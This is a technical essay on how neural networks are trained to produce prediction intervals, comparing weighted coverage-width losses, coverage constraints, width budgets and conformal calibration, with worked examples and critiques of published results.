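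Pearce and colleagues used s = 160 throughout, on data rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra (2024), in *Tube Loss*, compared trained bounds with the true ones on simulated data and found the same loss very sensitive to s. At their best setting, s = 200 and λ = 0.1, the 95% intervals covered 98% of outcomes and had a width of 2.17, compared with 1.90 for the true intervals. Their own method reached 95% coverage with a width of 1.78. Since the noise was uniform over a range of 2, intervals that narrow can cover at most 89% of outcomes in the long run, so part of that result must be due to chance or a mistake.

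### The quality-driven loss

Pearce and colleagues call their loss "quality-driven". It is

average width of the intervals that contain their outcome + λ × n/(α(1−α)) × max(0, (1−α) − smoothed coverage)²

Here n is the number of cases in a batch, the small random portion of the data that the network learns from at each step.

The width term leaves out intervals that missed, so the network gains nothing by narrowing them, but nothing limits their width either. Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, used the loss in a benchmark and got an average width of 1,077 on one dataset, where the other methods had widths below 1. They attribute this to the width term leaving out the misses. The standard error over the ten runs was almost as large as the average, so a single run probably caused the large average.

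The coverage term comes from a likelihood. For intervals with the nominal coverage, the number of hits in a large batch follows a binomial distribution that is close to normal. The negative logarithm of that normal density gives the squared term, and Pearce and colleagues then drop the penalty for covering too much. Because α(1−α)/n is the squared standard error of measured coverage, a shortfall of one standard error adds a penalty of λ, and a shortfall of two adds 4λ.

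The penalty is steep. In a batch of 100 with a 95% target, five misses cost nothing and the sixth costs λ/4.75, or 3.2 at λ = 15. The average widths in the experiments were between 0.17 and 2.48. Pearce and colleagues used λ = 15 for six of their ten datasets and picked other values for the remaining four. They compared their networks with networks that forecast a normal distribution, in both cases combining five networks. Some of the results, for 95% intervals:

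| Dataset | λ | Quality-driven: coverage, width | Normal forecast: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 15 | 92%, 1.16 | 89%, 0.87 |
| Concrete | 15 | 94%, 1.09 | 92%, 1.00 |
| Naval | 4 | 98%, 0.28 | 99%, 0.31 |
| Yacht | 6 | 96%, 0.17 | 98%, 0.30 |
| Wine | 30 | 92%, 2.33 | 90%, 2.50 |
| Protein | 40 | 95%, 2.27 | 96%, 2.69 |

The quality-driven intervals were 11.6% narrower on average, excluding Boston and Concrete, where they covered more but were wider. The reduction averages 19% on the four datasets with their own λ and 4.5% on the other four. Individual tuning may have helped, or those four datasets may suit the method. There is only one λ per dataset, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

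### Why λ matters in this loss at all

A squared penalty usually leaves coverage short of the target, but here the coefficient of the squared term is about 31,600 at λ = 15. If a penalty with that coefficient were applied to the coverage of the whole dataset, a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 0.25 would fall short by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Any λ from 4 to 40 would give practically the same interval.

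The penalty applies to batches, though, and batches are noisy. A network with perfect 95% intervals has more than five misses in 38% of its batches of 100, and each time the loss pushes its intervals outwards. Nothing pushes back when a batch happens to have too few misses, except the mild pressure from the width. The best interval for the average batch is therefore too wide. Ignoring the smoothing, I get the following for the same normal forecast:

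| λ | Best coverage with batches of 100 | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.9% | 1.15 |
| 15 | 98.4% | 1.20 |
| 40 | 98.7% | 1.24 |

The exact 95% interval is 0.98 wide. With batches of 1,000 and λ = 15, the best coverage would be between 96% and 97%. Pearce and colleagues included the factor n so that users wouldn't have to adjust λ to the batch size, but it only partly removes that need.

The published coverage is lower than this table suggests because networks also fit the noise in their training data, which makes their intervals too narrow for new cases. In tests with 200 simulated training points, single quality-driven networks aiming for 95% covered 91% to 93% of new outcomes. Combining five networks then widens the intervals, since the method averages their bounds and moves each average outwards by 1.96 times the standard deviation of the five values. λ is probably "a convenient lever"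 over coverage, as Pearce and colleagues call it, but it mostly balances batch noise, overfitting and the widening step against each other, so a good λ for one network and dataset is a poor guide to the right value for another.

### A calibration weight in place of the pinball loss

The pinball loss has no λ to set. Chung, Char and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, see this as a defect, because the loss fixes the balance between calibration and sharpness implicitly, and with flexible networks that balance can heavily favour sharpness.

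They support this with a proposition about finite datasets. If a model's quantile forecasts are perfectly calibrated on average on a dataset, there is always another model with a lower pinball loss and worse average calibration on the same data. The proof changes a single forecast. It takes an outcome that lies a distance g above its forecast for the quantile at level τ, which gives a loss of τg, and moves the forecast to τg/(2(1−τ)) above the outcome. The loss is now (1−τ) times the new distance, or τg/2, which is half of what it was. But one more outcome now lies below its forecast, so the observed share of such outcomes is too high by one case. For the 90% quantile and a gap of 1 °C, the forecast moves to 4.5 °C above the outcome, and the loss falls from 0.9 to 0.45.

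The proposition is correct but weaker than it sounds. The better-scoring model must have access to the outcome in advance, and on new data the expected pinball loss is still lowest at the true quantiles. In a dataset of 1,000 cases, calibration worsens by a tenth of a percentage point. The proposition matters only if real networks memorise many outcomes at once.

Chung and colleagues give evidence that training a network on the pinball loss can favor sharpness over calibration. They trained a network on simulated data with known noise. The loss on test data kept falling while calibration on the same data got worse, and at the point where validation would have stopped the training, the forecasts were sharper than the true noise allowed. Standard regularization, such as penalties on large parameters, mostly didn't help. On five of eight real datasets, the best-calibrated regularized network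 was worse calibrated than the unregularized one.

Their alternative for a quantile at level p is

(1 − λ) × calibration term + λ × width term

If too few outcomes lie below the forecast, the calibration term is the average distance by which outcomes exceed it, which pulls the forecast up. If too many lie below, the term is the average distance by which outcomes fall short of it, which pulls the forecast down. The term is zero when the share is exactly right. The width term is the distance between the quantiles at p and 1 − p, and it applies only while the pair contains more outcomes than it should. Here λ is the weight on width, so λ = 0.2 gives calibration four times the weight of width. Both terms are distances in the unit of the outcome, so changing the unit does not change their balance.

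With λ = 0, the network could learn to predict only the long-run distribution of outcomes. Like a climatological forecast, its predictions would be calibrated on average but little help in forecasting a particular day. Chung and colleagues therefore tried 20 evenly spaced values of λ between 0 and 1 and chose the one with the best calibration in the worst subgroup. For each of ten group sizes, they drew 20 random groups of cases and recorded the largest calibration error in any group.

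I doubt that this criterion does what it is meant to do. A climatological forecast and a perfect forecast both have the right share of outcomes below each quantile in any group drawn at random, apart from chance variation. Only groups whose members have something in common, such as unsettled days, would reveal the difference between the two forecasts. Random groups mainly add noise to overall calibration.

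The results for the Concrete data, where the task is to forecast the strength of concrete mixtures, show the effect of the explicit weight. Calibration error here is the average gap between observed and stated shares over 99 quantile levels. Both calibration error and the width of the 95% intervals are multiplied by 100.

| Training loss | Calibration error | Width | Pinball loss on test data | Interval score on test data |
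|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball | 9.3 | 7.0 | 0.085 | 2.04 |
| Combined, with λ | 5.6 | 17.3 | 0.118 | 1.47 |
| Interval score | 3.7 | 18.1 | 0.086 | 0.94 |

The combined loss cut the calibration error by 40% and made the intervals two and a half times as wide. The forecasts scored worse on the pinball loss and better on the interval score. Part of the drop in calibration error came from the choice of training batches. Chung and colleagues trained with the combined loss partly on batches of similar cases, and with the pinball loss on random batches. When both used batches of similar cases, the calibration error was 5.6 with the combined loss and 7.1 with the pinball loss.

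In the third row, training on the interval score, averaged over all nominal levels, gave the best calibration, and it did so without a λ. The interval score is the sum of two pinball losses multiplied by 2/α, so a 95% interval counts ten times as much in the average as a 50% interval, whereas the plain pinball loss counts them equally. This extra emphasis on the tails probably explains much of the difference in width. When a network learns all levels at once, its loss therefore weights the levels even if it has no explicit weights.

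On a larger problem, predicting ten properties of the plasma in the DIII-D fusion device with 100,000 training cases, the combined loss gave better calibration than the pinball loss for eight properties, tied for one and was worse for one. Its intervals were wider and its pinball loss on test data was higher for all ten. With 10,000 test cases, chance is unlikely to explain so regular a pattern. The weight improves calibration but makes the individual quantiles somewhat less accurate.

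### Width penalties with a known effect on coverage

Two losses from 2024 include the nominal coverage level in the main term, as the pinball loss does, and add a width penalty with a separate weight.

Relaxed quantile regression, the method of Pouplin and colleagues, aims for an interval with the right coverage without fixing how much probability lies on each side. It uses the product D = (y − l)(y − u), which is negative when the outcome is inside the interval and positive when it is outside:

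- outside: (1−α) × D
- inside: −α × D
- width penalty: λ × (u − l)²/2

Without the penalty, the expected loss is lowest at an interval with coverage 1−α. Pouplin and colleagues prove that the penalty lowers the coverage by exactly 2λ, whatever the distribution. They correct for this by raising the target coverage in the formula by 2λ.

The correction has a consequence that is easy to overlook. If m is the midpoint of the interval and w its width, then D = (y − m)² − w²/4. Raising the target by 2λ adds 2λD to the loss in every case, which is 2λ(y − m)² − λw²/2. The second part cancels the width penalty exactly. What remains is the original loss plus

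2λ × (y − m)²

So the corrected loss doesn't penalise width at all. It pulls the midpoint of the interval towards the mean of the outcome. For a symmetric forecast the midpoint is already there, and λ has no effect. For a lopsided one, λ chooses among the intervals with the right coverage. For the waiting time with an exponential distribution and a mean of one hour, the 90% intervals are:

| λ | Interval (hours) | Width |
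|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 to 3.93 | 3.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 to 3.71 | 3.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 2.98 | 2.93 |
| 0.76 | 0 to 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 1 | −0.07 to 2.30 | 2.37 |
| 50 | −0.30 to 2.30 | 2.60 |

Increasing λ narrows the interval until λ reaches 0.76, where the interval is as short as possible. Above 0.76, the interval widens again and includes negative waiting times. The best λ depends on the shape of the distribution, so it has to be chosen using the data.

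Pouplin and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated data with a target coverage of 80%. With symmetric noise, quantile regression and their method, with and without the penalty, all gave intervals of width 0.26. With asymmetric noise, quantile regression covered 80% with a width of 1.61. Their method covered 80% with a width of 1.72 without the penalty, and 81% with a width of 1.50 with it. This is the order expected from the calculation above. On real data, they chose λ from nine values between 0.01 and 50.

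The Tube Loss of Anand and colleagues is linear in the errors, which makes it less sensitive to outliers than a product of two errors. In its default form, the loss is 1−α times the distance to the nearest bound for an outcome outside the interval, and α times that distance for an outcome inside. The width penalty is δ × (u − l).

A small step shows how δ works. Raising the upper bound by ε saves (1−α)ε for each outcome above it, costs αε for each outcome in the upper half of the interval, and costs δε for the width. Setting the sum to zero, doing the same for the lower bound and adding the two gives

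coverage = 1 − α − 2δ

This is the same reduction as in relaxed quantile regression before the correction. For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1 and a 90% target, both penalties therefore give the same intervals:

| λ or δ | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3.29 |
| 0.01 | 88% | 3.11 |
| 0.05 | 80% | 2.56 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 2.07 |

Here δ does nothing that a lower nominal level wouldn't do. Its use is to undo overcoverage, and Anand and colleagues leave it at zero unless the intervals cover more than the target on validation data, which are cases set aside for choosing settings. (They deal with lopsided outcomes through a different setting, which shifts the whole interval up or down. On one simulated dataset it cut the width by 22% with hardly any change in coverage.)

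They illustrate tuning δ on the Servo dataset, which has 167 rows. With a target of 80%, cross-validation gave a coverage of 82%. They raised δ until coverage fell to 80%, and report that the width on the test data fell by about 44%. For a normal forecast, going from 82% to 80% coverage narrows an interval by only 4.4%. The outcomes in this dataset may be distributed very unevenly, or the 44% may be an error. Either way, the evidence is weak, because two percentage points of coverage on the 150 validation cases is three outcomes, and coverage on the 17 test cases has a standard error of almost ten points.

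Anand and colleagues also ran the benchmark of Pouplin and colleagues, with a 90% target. On the Protein data, the Tube Loss covered 92.2% with a width of 1.68, and relaxed quantile regression covered 88.5% with a width of 1.50. Ranking the two methods requires choosing a weight for coverage against width. If every gain in coverage counts equally, the Tube Loss is better when a full unit of coverage (100 percentage points) is worth more than 4.9 units of width. If only coverage up to 90% counts, the threshold is 11.8.

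### Weights hidden in the implementation

Two teams can report the same λ but train with very different weightings of coverage against width, because other factors in the code multiply λ. The quality-driven loss has several such factors.

The loss multiplies the squared shortfall in coverage by λ and by n/(α(1−α)), where n is the batch size. With batches of 100, the second factor is 2,105 for 95% intervals and 10,101 for 99% intervals. Pouplin and colleagues used batches of up to 10,000 when they included the loss in their benchmark, so on their largest datasets the same λ gave a squared shortfall 100 times the weight it would have with batches of 100.

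The factor n causes a subtler problem in methods that withhold an interval for the most uncertain cases. Suppose the method keeps 30% of a batch and measures coverage on those cases, but the code still sets n to the size of the full batch. At the target coverage, the penalty's average push to widen the intervals is proportional to n divided by the square root of the number of cases kept. In large batches, this push is then 1/√0.3 ≈ 1.8 times as strong as when the method keeps every case, and 3.3 times as strong as it would be if n counted only the kept cases. This extra emphasis on coverage is unintended and changes with the share of cases kept.

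The scale of the data also matters, because the width term is in the unit of the outcome. Pearce and colleagues divided outcomes by their standard deviation, while Pouplin and colleagues divided them by their mean. For the Power dataset, which records a power plant's output, the mean is 454 and the standard deviation 17, so the second method makes every width 27 times smaller. A λ copied from the first set-up to the second would count coverage 27 times as heavily relative to width. With the smoothing setting s kept at 160, the grey area around a bound would also be 27 times larger relative to the spread of the data. In the benchmark, the quality-driven loss covered only 62% on this dataset against a target of 90%, with intervals at least seven times as wide as those of any other method. Pouplin and colleagues did tune λ, but a mismatch of scale may still have contributed to this result.

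Pouplin and colleagues give the quality-driven loss without squaring the coverage shortfall. That may be a misprint, but if their code also omitted the square, the penalty for a shortfall of two percentage points would be 50 times as large as in the original loss.

Finally, averaging the width of the captured intervals requires dividing by the number of hits, so a batch without hits gives zero divided by zero and training breaks down. Anand and colleagues report that the loss often produced undefined values in deep forecasting networks, and this is one way it can happen. A later variant that adds penalties on the point forecast and on crossing bounds trained more reliably, but on two of their six time series it covered 43% and 79% of outcomes instead of 95%.

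### Choosing the weight on validation data

When the theory gives no value for λ, most authors try several and keep the one that does best on validation data. A common rule is to choose the λ that gives the narrowest intervals among those that reach the nominal coverage.

Such a search can have a strong tendency to pick lucky settings. Suppose 20 trained networks all have a true coverage of 88%. On 200 validation cases, each has about a 22% chance of showing coverage of 90% or more. If their results were independent, at least one network would pass in more than 99% of searches. Its intervals would also be about 5% narrower than those of an equally good model with 90% true coverage, so the rule would select it over that model. In practice, the networks are validated on the same cases, so their results are correlated, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

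The benchmark results of Pouplin and colleagues fit this pattern. They searched 189 combinations of nine values of λ, three dropout rates (the share of the network that training switches off at random) and seven learning rates. For each combination, they also picked the training step with the narrowest intervals that reached the target. Average coverage on the test data was below 90% on 10 of 12 datasets, and 89.2% overall. Quantile regression, which has no λ and so presumably only 21 combinations, averaged 89.8% and fell below 90% on seven datasets. The shortfall is small and well within the 2.5-point margin they allow, but slight undercoverage also makes intervals slightly narrower, and they judge the winner by width.

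The effect is much larger when the selection happens separately for every forecast. Pouplin and colleagues also tested a network that learns all quantiles at once, and built 90% intervals from it in two ways. One always used the 5% and 95% quantiles, and the other used the narrowest pair of quantiles 90 points apart for each case. The narrowest pair had lower coverage on all nine datasets. On the Energy data, it covered 50% of outcomes, while the fixed pair covered 73%. They compare this to overfitting, since the narrowest pair is more likely than a random one to be narrow by mistake.

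Small datasets make λ harder to tune. Pearce and colleagues chose λ together with four other settings on a single split, with 20% of the data for validation. The Yacht dataset has 308 rows, which leaves about 60 validation cases, so the standard error of a 95% coverage is 2.8 points. With so few cases, a tuner can't tell a λ that gives 93% coverage from one that gives 97%. The 43% reduction in width on this dataset also accounts for almost half of the average improvement in the paper.

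Some simple precautions make the choice of λ more reliable. Cross-validation uses every case for validation once, which reduces the noise. Training the network several times for each value of λ, from different random starting points, shows how much of the difference between two values is due to chance. A paper should report coverage measured on data that played no part in choosing λ. Choosing λ by the interval score also helps, because a single case that happens to fall just inside a bound hardly changes the score. So does using fresh data to correct the coverage after training.

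### What a sensitivity table has to show

A table of results at several weights is the most direct way to find out whether the choice matters. It is only useful if it includes more than overall coverage and average width. Here is one for the settled and unsettled days (standard deviations of 1 °C and 3 °C), with a one-sided penalty and a target of 90%:

| λ (°C) | Overall coverage | Settled days | Unsettled days | Average width (°C) | Interval score |
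|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 90% | 55% | 3.93 | 12.13 |
| 15 | 85% | 94% | 76% | 5.42 | 9.18 |
| 25 | 90% | 96% | 84% | 6.27 | 8.58 |
| 100 | 90% | 96% | 84% | 6.27 | 8.58 |

At λ = 10, the savings in width come mostly from the unsettled days, where almost half of the outcomes fall outside the interval. With only overall coverage and width to compare, every row would look like a reasonable trade-off. By the interval score for a 90% interval, the savings don't make up for the missed outcomes. The weight has no effect above the threshold of 20.3, as the two identical rows at the bottom show. A table that stopped at 15 or started at 25 would make the weight seem either critical or irrelevant.

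Real data would add noise to every cell, so the table also needs the number of cases and the spread over repeated training runs. With 200 cases, the standard error of the overall coverage is about 3 points in the top row and 2 in the bottom rows, which is enough to make 85% and 90% hard to distinguish. The effect of λ depends on the batch size, the smoothing setting, the scale of the outcome and the form of the penalty, so the caption has to include all four for readers to convert the weight to another set-up. Comparisons between methods also need the width of each method at the same coverage. A method that reaches 90% coverage with a width of 6.3 and one that reaches 87% with a width of 5.8 may be on the same frontier of coverage and width, and may differ only in λ.

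## Replacing the weight with a coverage requirement

Forecasters who can't put a price on coverage still have a nominal level, so they can ask for the narrowest intervals that reach it:

minimise average width, subject to coverage ≥ 1−α

### The weight that the data set

Solving this problem produces a weight as a by-product. The standard technique adds the requirement to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

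average width + λ × ((1−α) − coverage)

and adjusts λ until the minimum has exactly the required coverage. At that point λ is the slope of the coverage-width frontier, or the extra width that another unit of coverage would take. For a normal forecast and a 95% requirement it is the familiar 17.1σ, but now it follows the data. If σ doubles, the multiplier doubles and coverage stays at 95%. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes nothing either.

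Researchers who train neural networks to produce intervals often find the multiplier by trial. Huang, Lam and Zhang, in *Conditional Coverage Estimation for High-Quality Prediction Intervals*, train a network to minimize width plus λ times the smoothed miss rate, and adjust λ until coverage on validation data passes the target. The final value of λ has no meaning beyond the coverage it gives.

Askanazi and colleagues derive the one-sided penalty from a game in which an adversary chooses the weight w after seeing the forecaster's interval. The forecaster's loss is the interval's width plus w × ((1−α) − hit), where hit is 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. The adversary's gain is the second term. When coverage exceeds 1−α, that term is negative on average, so the adversary sets w to zero and the extra width does not reduce the forecaster's loss.

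If the adversary has to choose w first, its best choice is the multiplier. For a normal forecast with σ = 1 and a 95% target, that is w = 17.1, and the forecaster's lowest possible loss is 3.92. The loss falls to 3.79 at w = 10, because the forecaster can narrow the interval and accept lower coverage, and to 3.73 at w = 30, because the credit for coverage above 95% exceeds the width needed to get it.

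Askanazi and colleagues present the result as advice for building intervals. They see no compelling reason to rule out someone else's forecast because its coverage is slightly low.

### Meeting the requirement on new data

Intervals that just meet a coverage requirement on past data will often miss it on new data. Chen and colleagues therefore require coverage of 1−α+t on the training data, where t is a safety margin. A larger margin reduces the risk of undercoverage but widens the intervals. For a normal forecast, raising the target from 95% to 96% adds about 5% to the width.

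They prove that, with high probability, a suitable t brings true coverage up to the nominal level and gives an average width that exceeds the best the model could achieve by an amount that shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size. More flexible models need more data. The theorem is of little use for setting actual margins, though, because for 95% intervals it applies only if t is at most 1.25 points. Meeting that limit with 90% confidence takes about 28,000 cases, even before accounting for the model's flexibility.

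Their practical method uses validation data instead. They train candidate networks with different weights on how far misses fall outside the interval, then pick the narrowest candidate whose coverage beats the target by a margin. The margin is a multiple of the standard error of the candidate's coverage. The multiple grows with the number of candidates and shrinks if they tend to hit and miss on the same cases. With 200 validation cases and a 95% target, a search without a margin accepts any candidate with at least 190 hits. For 90% confidence that the chosen candidate's true coverage meets the target, a single candidate needs 194 hits, and each of 20 unrelated candidates needs 196.

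The experiments used three simulated and five real datasets. Chen and colleagues measured the share of repeated runs in which coverage on the test data reached 95%, aiming for 90%. The table gives averages over the eight datasets.

| Method | Runs reaching 95% coverage | Width relative to no margin |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 36% | 1 |
| Margin scaled to each candidate's standard error | 88% | 1.34 |
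| Margin without that scaling | 99% | 1.67 |
| CV+, a conformal method based on cross-validation | 97% | 1.61 |

Intervals with a true coverage of exactly 95% would meet the coverage requirement about half the time, and the search without a margin meets it less often. Adding a margin to meet it more reliably makes the intervals at least a third wider. CV+ gave narrower intervals than either version of the margin on the real datasets Boston and Concrete, but much wider ones on Wine.

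The weight still generates the candidates, and the forecaster has to pick a confidence level for the margin. But a poorly chosen list of weights now makes the intervals wider, rather than lowering coverage without the forecaster noticing.

### Fixing the width instead

Rosenfeld, Mansour and Yom-Tov (2017), in *Discriminative Learning of Prediction Intervals*, reverse the problem by fixing a budget B for the average width and minimising the share of misses. This suits a user with a fixed amount to spread over many cases, such as a grid operator with a yearly sum for reserve power. Solving for a range of budgets gives the frontier, from which a forecaster can read off the budget for any coverage.

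The number of misses is hard to minimise. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even with linear bounds, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. They replace the count with the distance by which outcomes fall outside the interval. This makes the problem convex, so a standard solver can find the best answer. For each width budget, some limit on the average distance gives the same solution.

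Replacing the miss count with the distance of the misses changes which intervals are best, as well as how hard they are to find. Rosenfeld and colleagues stress that a width budget lets the method "sacrifice" some cases for others, and it does so when minimising the miss count. For example, if σ is 1 °C on settled days and 3 °C on unsettled days, and the average width is limited to 6.27 °C, the fewest misses come from covering 96% of settled days and 84% of unsettled days, or 90% overall. But minimising distance under a width budget is the same as minimising the interval score for some nominal level, so a model that can set every width freely covers both kinds of day equally, at 88%. With distance, the method sacrifices some cases only to the extent that the model is too simple to avoid it.

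Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their method with linear models on eight public datasets. At width budgets that gave it about 10% misses, it missed least on seven datasets and came a close second on the other. Letting the width vary between cases cut misses by roughly 20% compared with the same method at constant width. The drawback is that a narrow interval can mean either that the forecast is very certain or that it is so uncertain that widening the interval would waste the budget. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested attaching an estimated hit probability to each interval, and Huang and colleagues later did so with extra network outputs trained on past hits and misses.

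### Computing the whole frontier

A forecaster who can't set a coverage target or a width limit in advance can compute many points on the frontier and choose afterwards. One set of intervals dominates another if it is better on coverage or width and no worse on the other. A multi-objective search looks for sets that no other set dominates.

He, Zhu and Wang (2024), in *A Novel Neural Network-based Multi-objective Evolution Lower Upper Bound Estimation Method*, did this for electricity demand in Australia. Their evolutionary algorithm keeps 100 copies of a small network, each with its own parameters. In each of 200 rounds it mixes and perturbs them, then keeps the undominated ones, dropping those that lie too close together. One criterion is normalised width. The other is the average distance outside the interval, also divided by the range of outcomes, and coverage itself plays no part in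 the search. For New South Wales, five points on the test data were:

| Average distance outside | Coverage | Width | Nominal level at which the interval score ties with the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 93.8% | 0.239 | 97.5% |
| 0.0008 | 91.1% | 0.207 | 90.6% |
| 0.0024 | 83.9% | 0.172 | 79.1% |
| 0.0047 | 77.9% | 0.150 | 74.4% |
| 0.0096 | 63.0% | 0.111 | |

The last column can be calculated from the others. Moving from the first row to the second saves 0.032 of width and adds 0.0004 of distance, a ratio of 81. This is about the penalty the interval score uses for a nominal level of 97.5%. So with distance as the second criterion, choosing a point on the frontier amounts to choosing a nominal level, and a forecaster who already has one can choose the point with the lowest interval score. For 95%, that is the second row, which covers only 91.1%.

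He and colleagues choose by a limit on the average distance instead, and offer five limits without a reason to prefer any of them. When they compare their network with other methods, they switch to the narrowest point with more than 95% coverage, apparently judged on the test data. That gives 96.0% coverage at a width of 0.258. The best rival, a recurrent network, covered 93.8% at a width of 0.289 and had no such set of points to choose from. The advantage still looks real, because the intervals in the first row of the table have the same coverage as the rival's and are 17% narrower.

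The search took six minutes for a network with 25 parameters, and He and colleagues consider it too slow for deep networks.

### What a sweep over weights skips

Minimising width − λ × coverage for many values of λ finds the whole frontier for a normal forecast, but it can miss part of the frontier when the forecast has two peaks.

Suppose a cold front has a 50% chance of arriving tomorrow. The maximum temperature will be near 10 °C if it arrives and near 20 °C if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 1 °C in each case. At a given λ, the two candidates are an interval around one peak, 2z wide, and an interval from 10 − z to 20 + z. Both have endpoints where the density is 1/λ, so z is the same. The second interval is 10 °C wider and covers 50 percentage points more, so it is the better choice when λ/2 exceeds 10, or λ exceeds 20.

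At λ = 20, z is 1.66. Just below that weight the best interval is 3.3 °C wide and covers 45%, and just above it the best interval is 13.3 °C wide and covers 95%. No weight gives a coverage between 45% and 95%, so a finer sweep would not help.

Requiring 90% coverage directly gives an interval from 8.7 to 21.3 °C, which is 12.6 °C wide. The multiplier for this requirement is 11.4, but a forecaster who used 11.4 as a weight would get an interval around one peak with 40% coverage, because the 90% interval is only a local minimum. Huang and colleagues' tuning parameter would skip the target in the same way. A one-sided penalty with a λ above about 20.6 does reach the 90% interval, because its kink lies at the target.

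In general, a weighted sum finds a point only if the whole frontier lies on or above some straight line through that point. In the example, the frontier between 45% and 95% bulges above the line that joins them. A forecaster could get below the frontier by issuing the narrow interval on about one day in ten, chosen at random, and the wide one on the other days, which would give 90% coverage and an average width of 12.3 °C. In *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) exploit this kind of bulge with the same trick as Pinson and Tastu's random forecast. In experiments where they added a bias to the outcomes to imitate a wrong model, the trick shortened intervals on nine of ten real datasets with coverage practically unchanged. They offer it as a warning and propose checking how much the width for the same case varies between runs.

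### Correcting the coverage afterwards

Conformal calibration leaves training alone and repairs the coverage with fresh data. Le Bars and Humbert (2025), in *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, describe the common "split" version, which works as follows for a model that issues intervals:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data, with any loss and any weight.
2. For each of the n remaining cases, compute a score: the distance by which the outcome fell outside its interval, or minus the distance to the nearer bound if it fell inside.
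3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Move both bounds of every future interval out by q, or in if q is negative.

The weather service's ten forecasts have scores from −3 (days 1 and 5) to 2 (day 9). The position, 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, rounds up to 10, so q is the largest score, and the service should add 2 °C on each side. Simply requiring 90% coverage on the same ten days would have added only 1 °C. With eight cases the position would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the method returns infinitely wide intervals. A 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration cases and a 95% interval at least 19.

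The guarantee requires exchangeability, the assumption that past and future cases would be equally probable in any order. The next case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all n+1 scores, so it is at most q with probability at least 1−α. If ties are impossible, this probability is also at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). With 90% intervals and 200 calibration cases, coverage is therefore between 90% and 90.5%, however bad the model is.

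That probability averages over calibration sets as well as future cases. With 200 calibration cases, the coverage of the resulting intervals has a standard error of about two points, so many forecasters who follow the procedure will have 88% coverage without knowing it. Chen and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to use their own margin, which aims to reach the target with a stated confidence.

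Le Bars and Humbert point out that the calibration step itself searches for the smallest width that meets a coverage requirement, adjusting only q. Training determines everything else about the intervals, so the training weight still matters. The next table shows intervals for settled and unsettled days after training with three weights on plain coverage, then conformal calibration to 90% with plenty of data.

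| Training weight λ | Added to each bound | Coverage, settled days | Coverage, unsettled days | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.59 °C | almost 100% | 80% | 7.11 °C |
| 20.3 | 0 | 96% | 84% | 6.27 °C |
| 100 | −1.23 °C | 86% | 94% | 7.08 °C |

All three rows have 90% coverage overall. The weight now decides which days get it and how much width the repair wastes.

### Narrow intervals under a conformal guarantee

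Researchers have recently tried to choose the model so that the calibrated intervals are narrow. The usual method predicts the mean by least squares, then adds and subtracts the same q. For the exponential waiting time with a mean of one hour, this gives 90% intervals from −0.30 to 2.30 hours. Le Bars and Humbert instead choose the prediction that minimises the 90% quantile of the absolute error, because q estimates that quantile. The interval becomes 0 to 2.30 hours, which is 12% narrower at the same coverage. Their analysis also suggests using more of the data for fitting than for calibration.

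*Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the idea to intervals whose centre and half-width both depend on the case. If the model is flexible enough and the shortest interval is unique, the learned interval converges to the shortest one. The conformal correction, which is a multiplier here, then tends to 1, so calibration is needed only to correct for errors in training.

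A coverage requirement still leaves the split of misses between the two sides to be tuned. *Asymptotic length of conformal prediction intervals under different tail allocations* (2026) shows that using equal tails generally affects width, even when each bound is calibrated separately, and that choosing the split with the smallest fitted width from a grid can reach the best split in the limit.

*On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (2025) proves that no interval with guaranteed coverage for every distribution and a finite sample has the shortest average length. An interval can therefore be the narrowest only within some class of models or under some assumption about the data.

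### Rare kinds of case

Huang and colleagues give an example in which the narrowest intervals with 95% coverage are useless in the cases where they matter. In 95% of cases the outcome is always 0. In the other 5%, which the forecaster can recognise in advance, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The narrowest intervals therefore have zero width everywhere, so they contain every outcome in the common cases and none in the rare ones.

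None of the three approaches rules out these intervals. They meet the requirement, nothing on the frontier is narrower, and conformal calibration corrects them by little or nothing because 95% of the scores are zero. A requirement on pooled coverage removes the arbitrary weight but has the same weakness as CWC.

The remedy is a separate coverage requirement for each kind of case. Requiring 90% coverage on settled days and 90% on unsettled days gives two multipliers, 9.7 and 29.1, in proportion to the two standard deviations. The average width rises from 6.27 to 6.58 °C, a 5% increase that seems acceptable. *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds such requirements into a game like that of Askanazi and colleagues, with one side enforcing coverage across groups, or across a set of possible shifts in the mix of cases, and the other minimising length.

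Setting a separate coverage requirement for each group takes enough data in every group. If a group makes up 5% of the data, 200 calibration cases include about ten from it, and a 95% conformal interval for that group is infinitely wide. A finite interval needs at least 19 cases from the group, which takes about 380 calibration cases in total. The forecaster also has to name the groups beforehand, and a group that nobody thought of has no coverage requirement of its own.

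### Changing conditions

All three approaches are fitted to past data, and exchangeability fails when the future differs from the past. Suppose a forecaster tunes on equal numbers of settled and unsettled days, and 80% of days in the next season are unsettled. The narrowest pooled intervals then cover 86% of outcomes instead of 90%. Intervals tuned to cover 90% on each kind of day still cover 90%, which is another argument for separate requirements. Separate requirements don't protect against larger errors, however. If both standard deviations increase by a fifth, coverage falls to 83%.

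If only the mix of cases changes, conformal calibration can reweight the calibration data. In the example, each unsettled day would count 1.6 times and each settled day 0.4 times. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives optimal sets for this case, but its guarantees require knowing the true ratio between the new and old frequencies. They also apply only to overall coverage, so coverage on unsettled days may still fall below the target.

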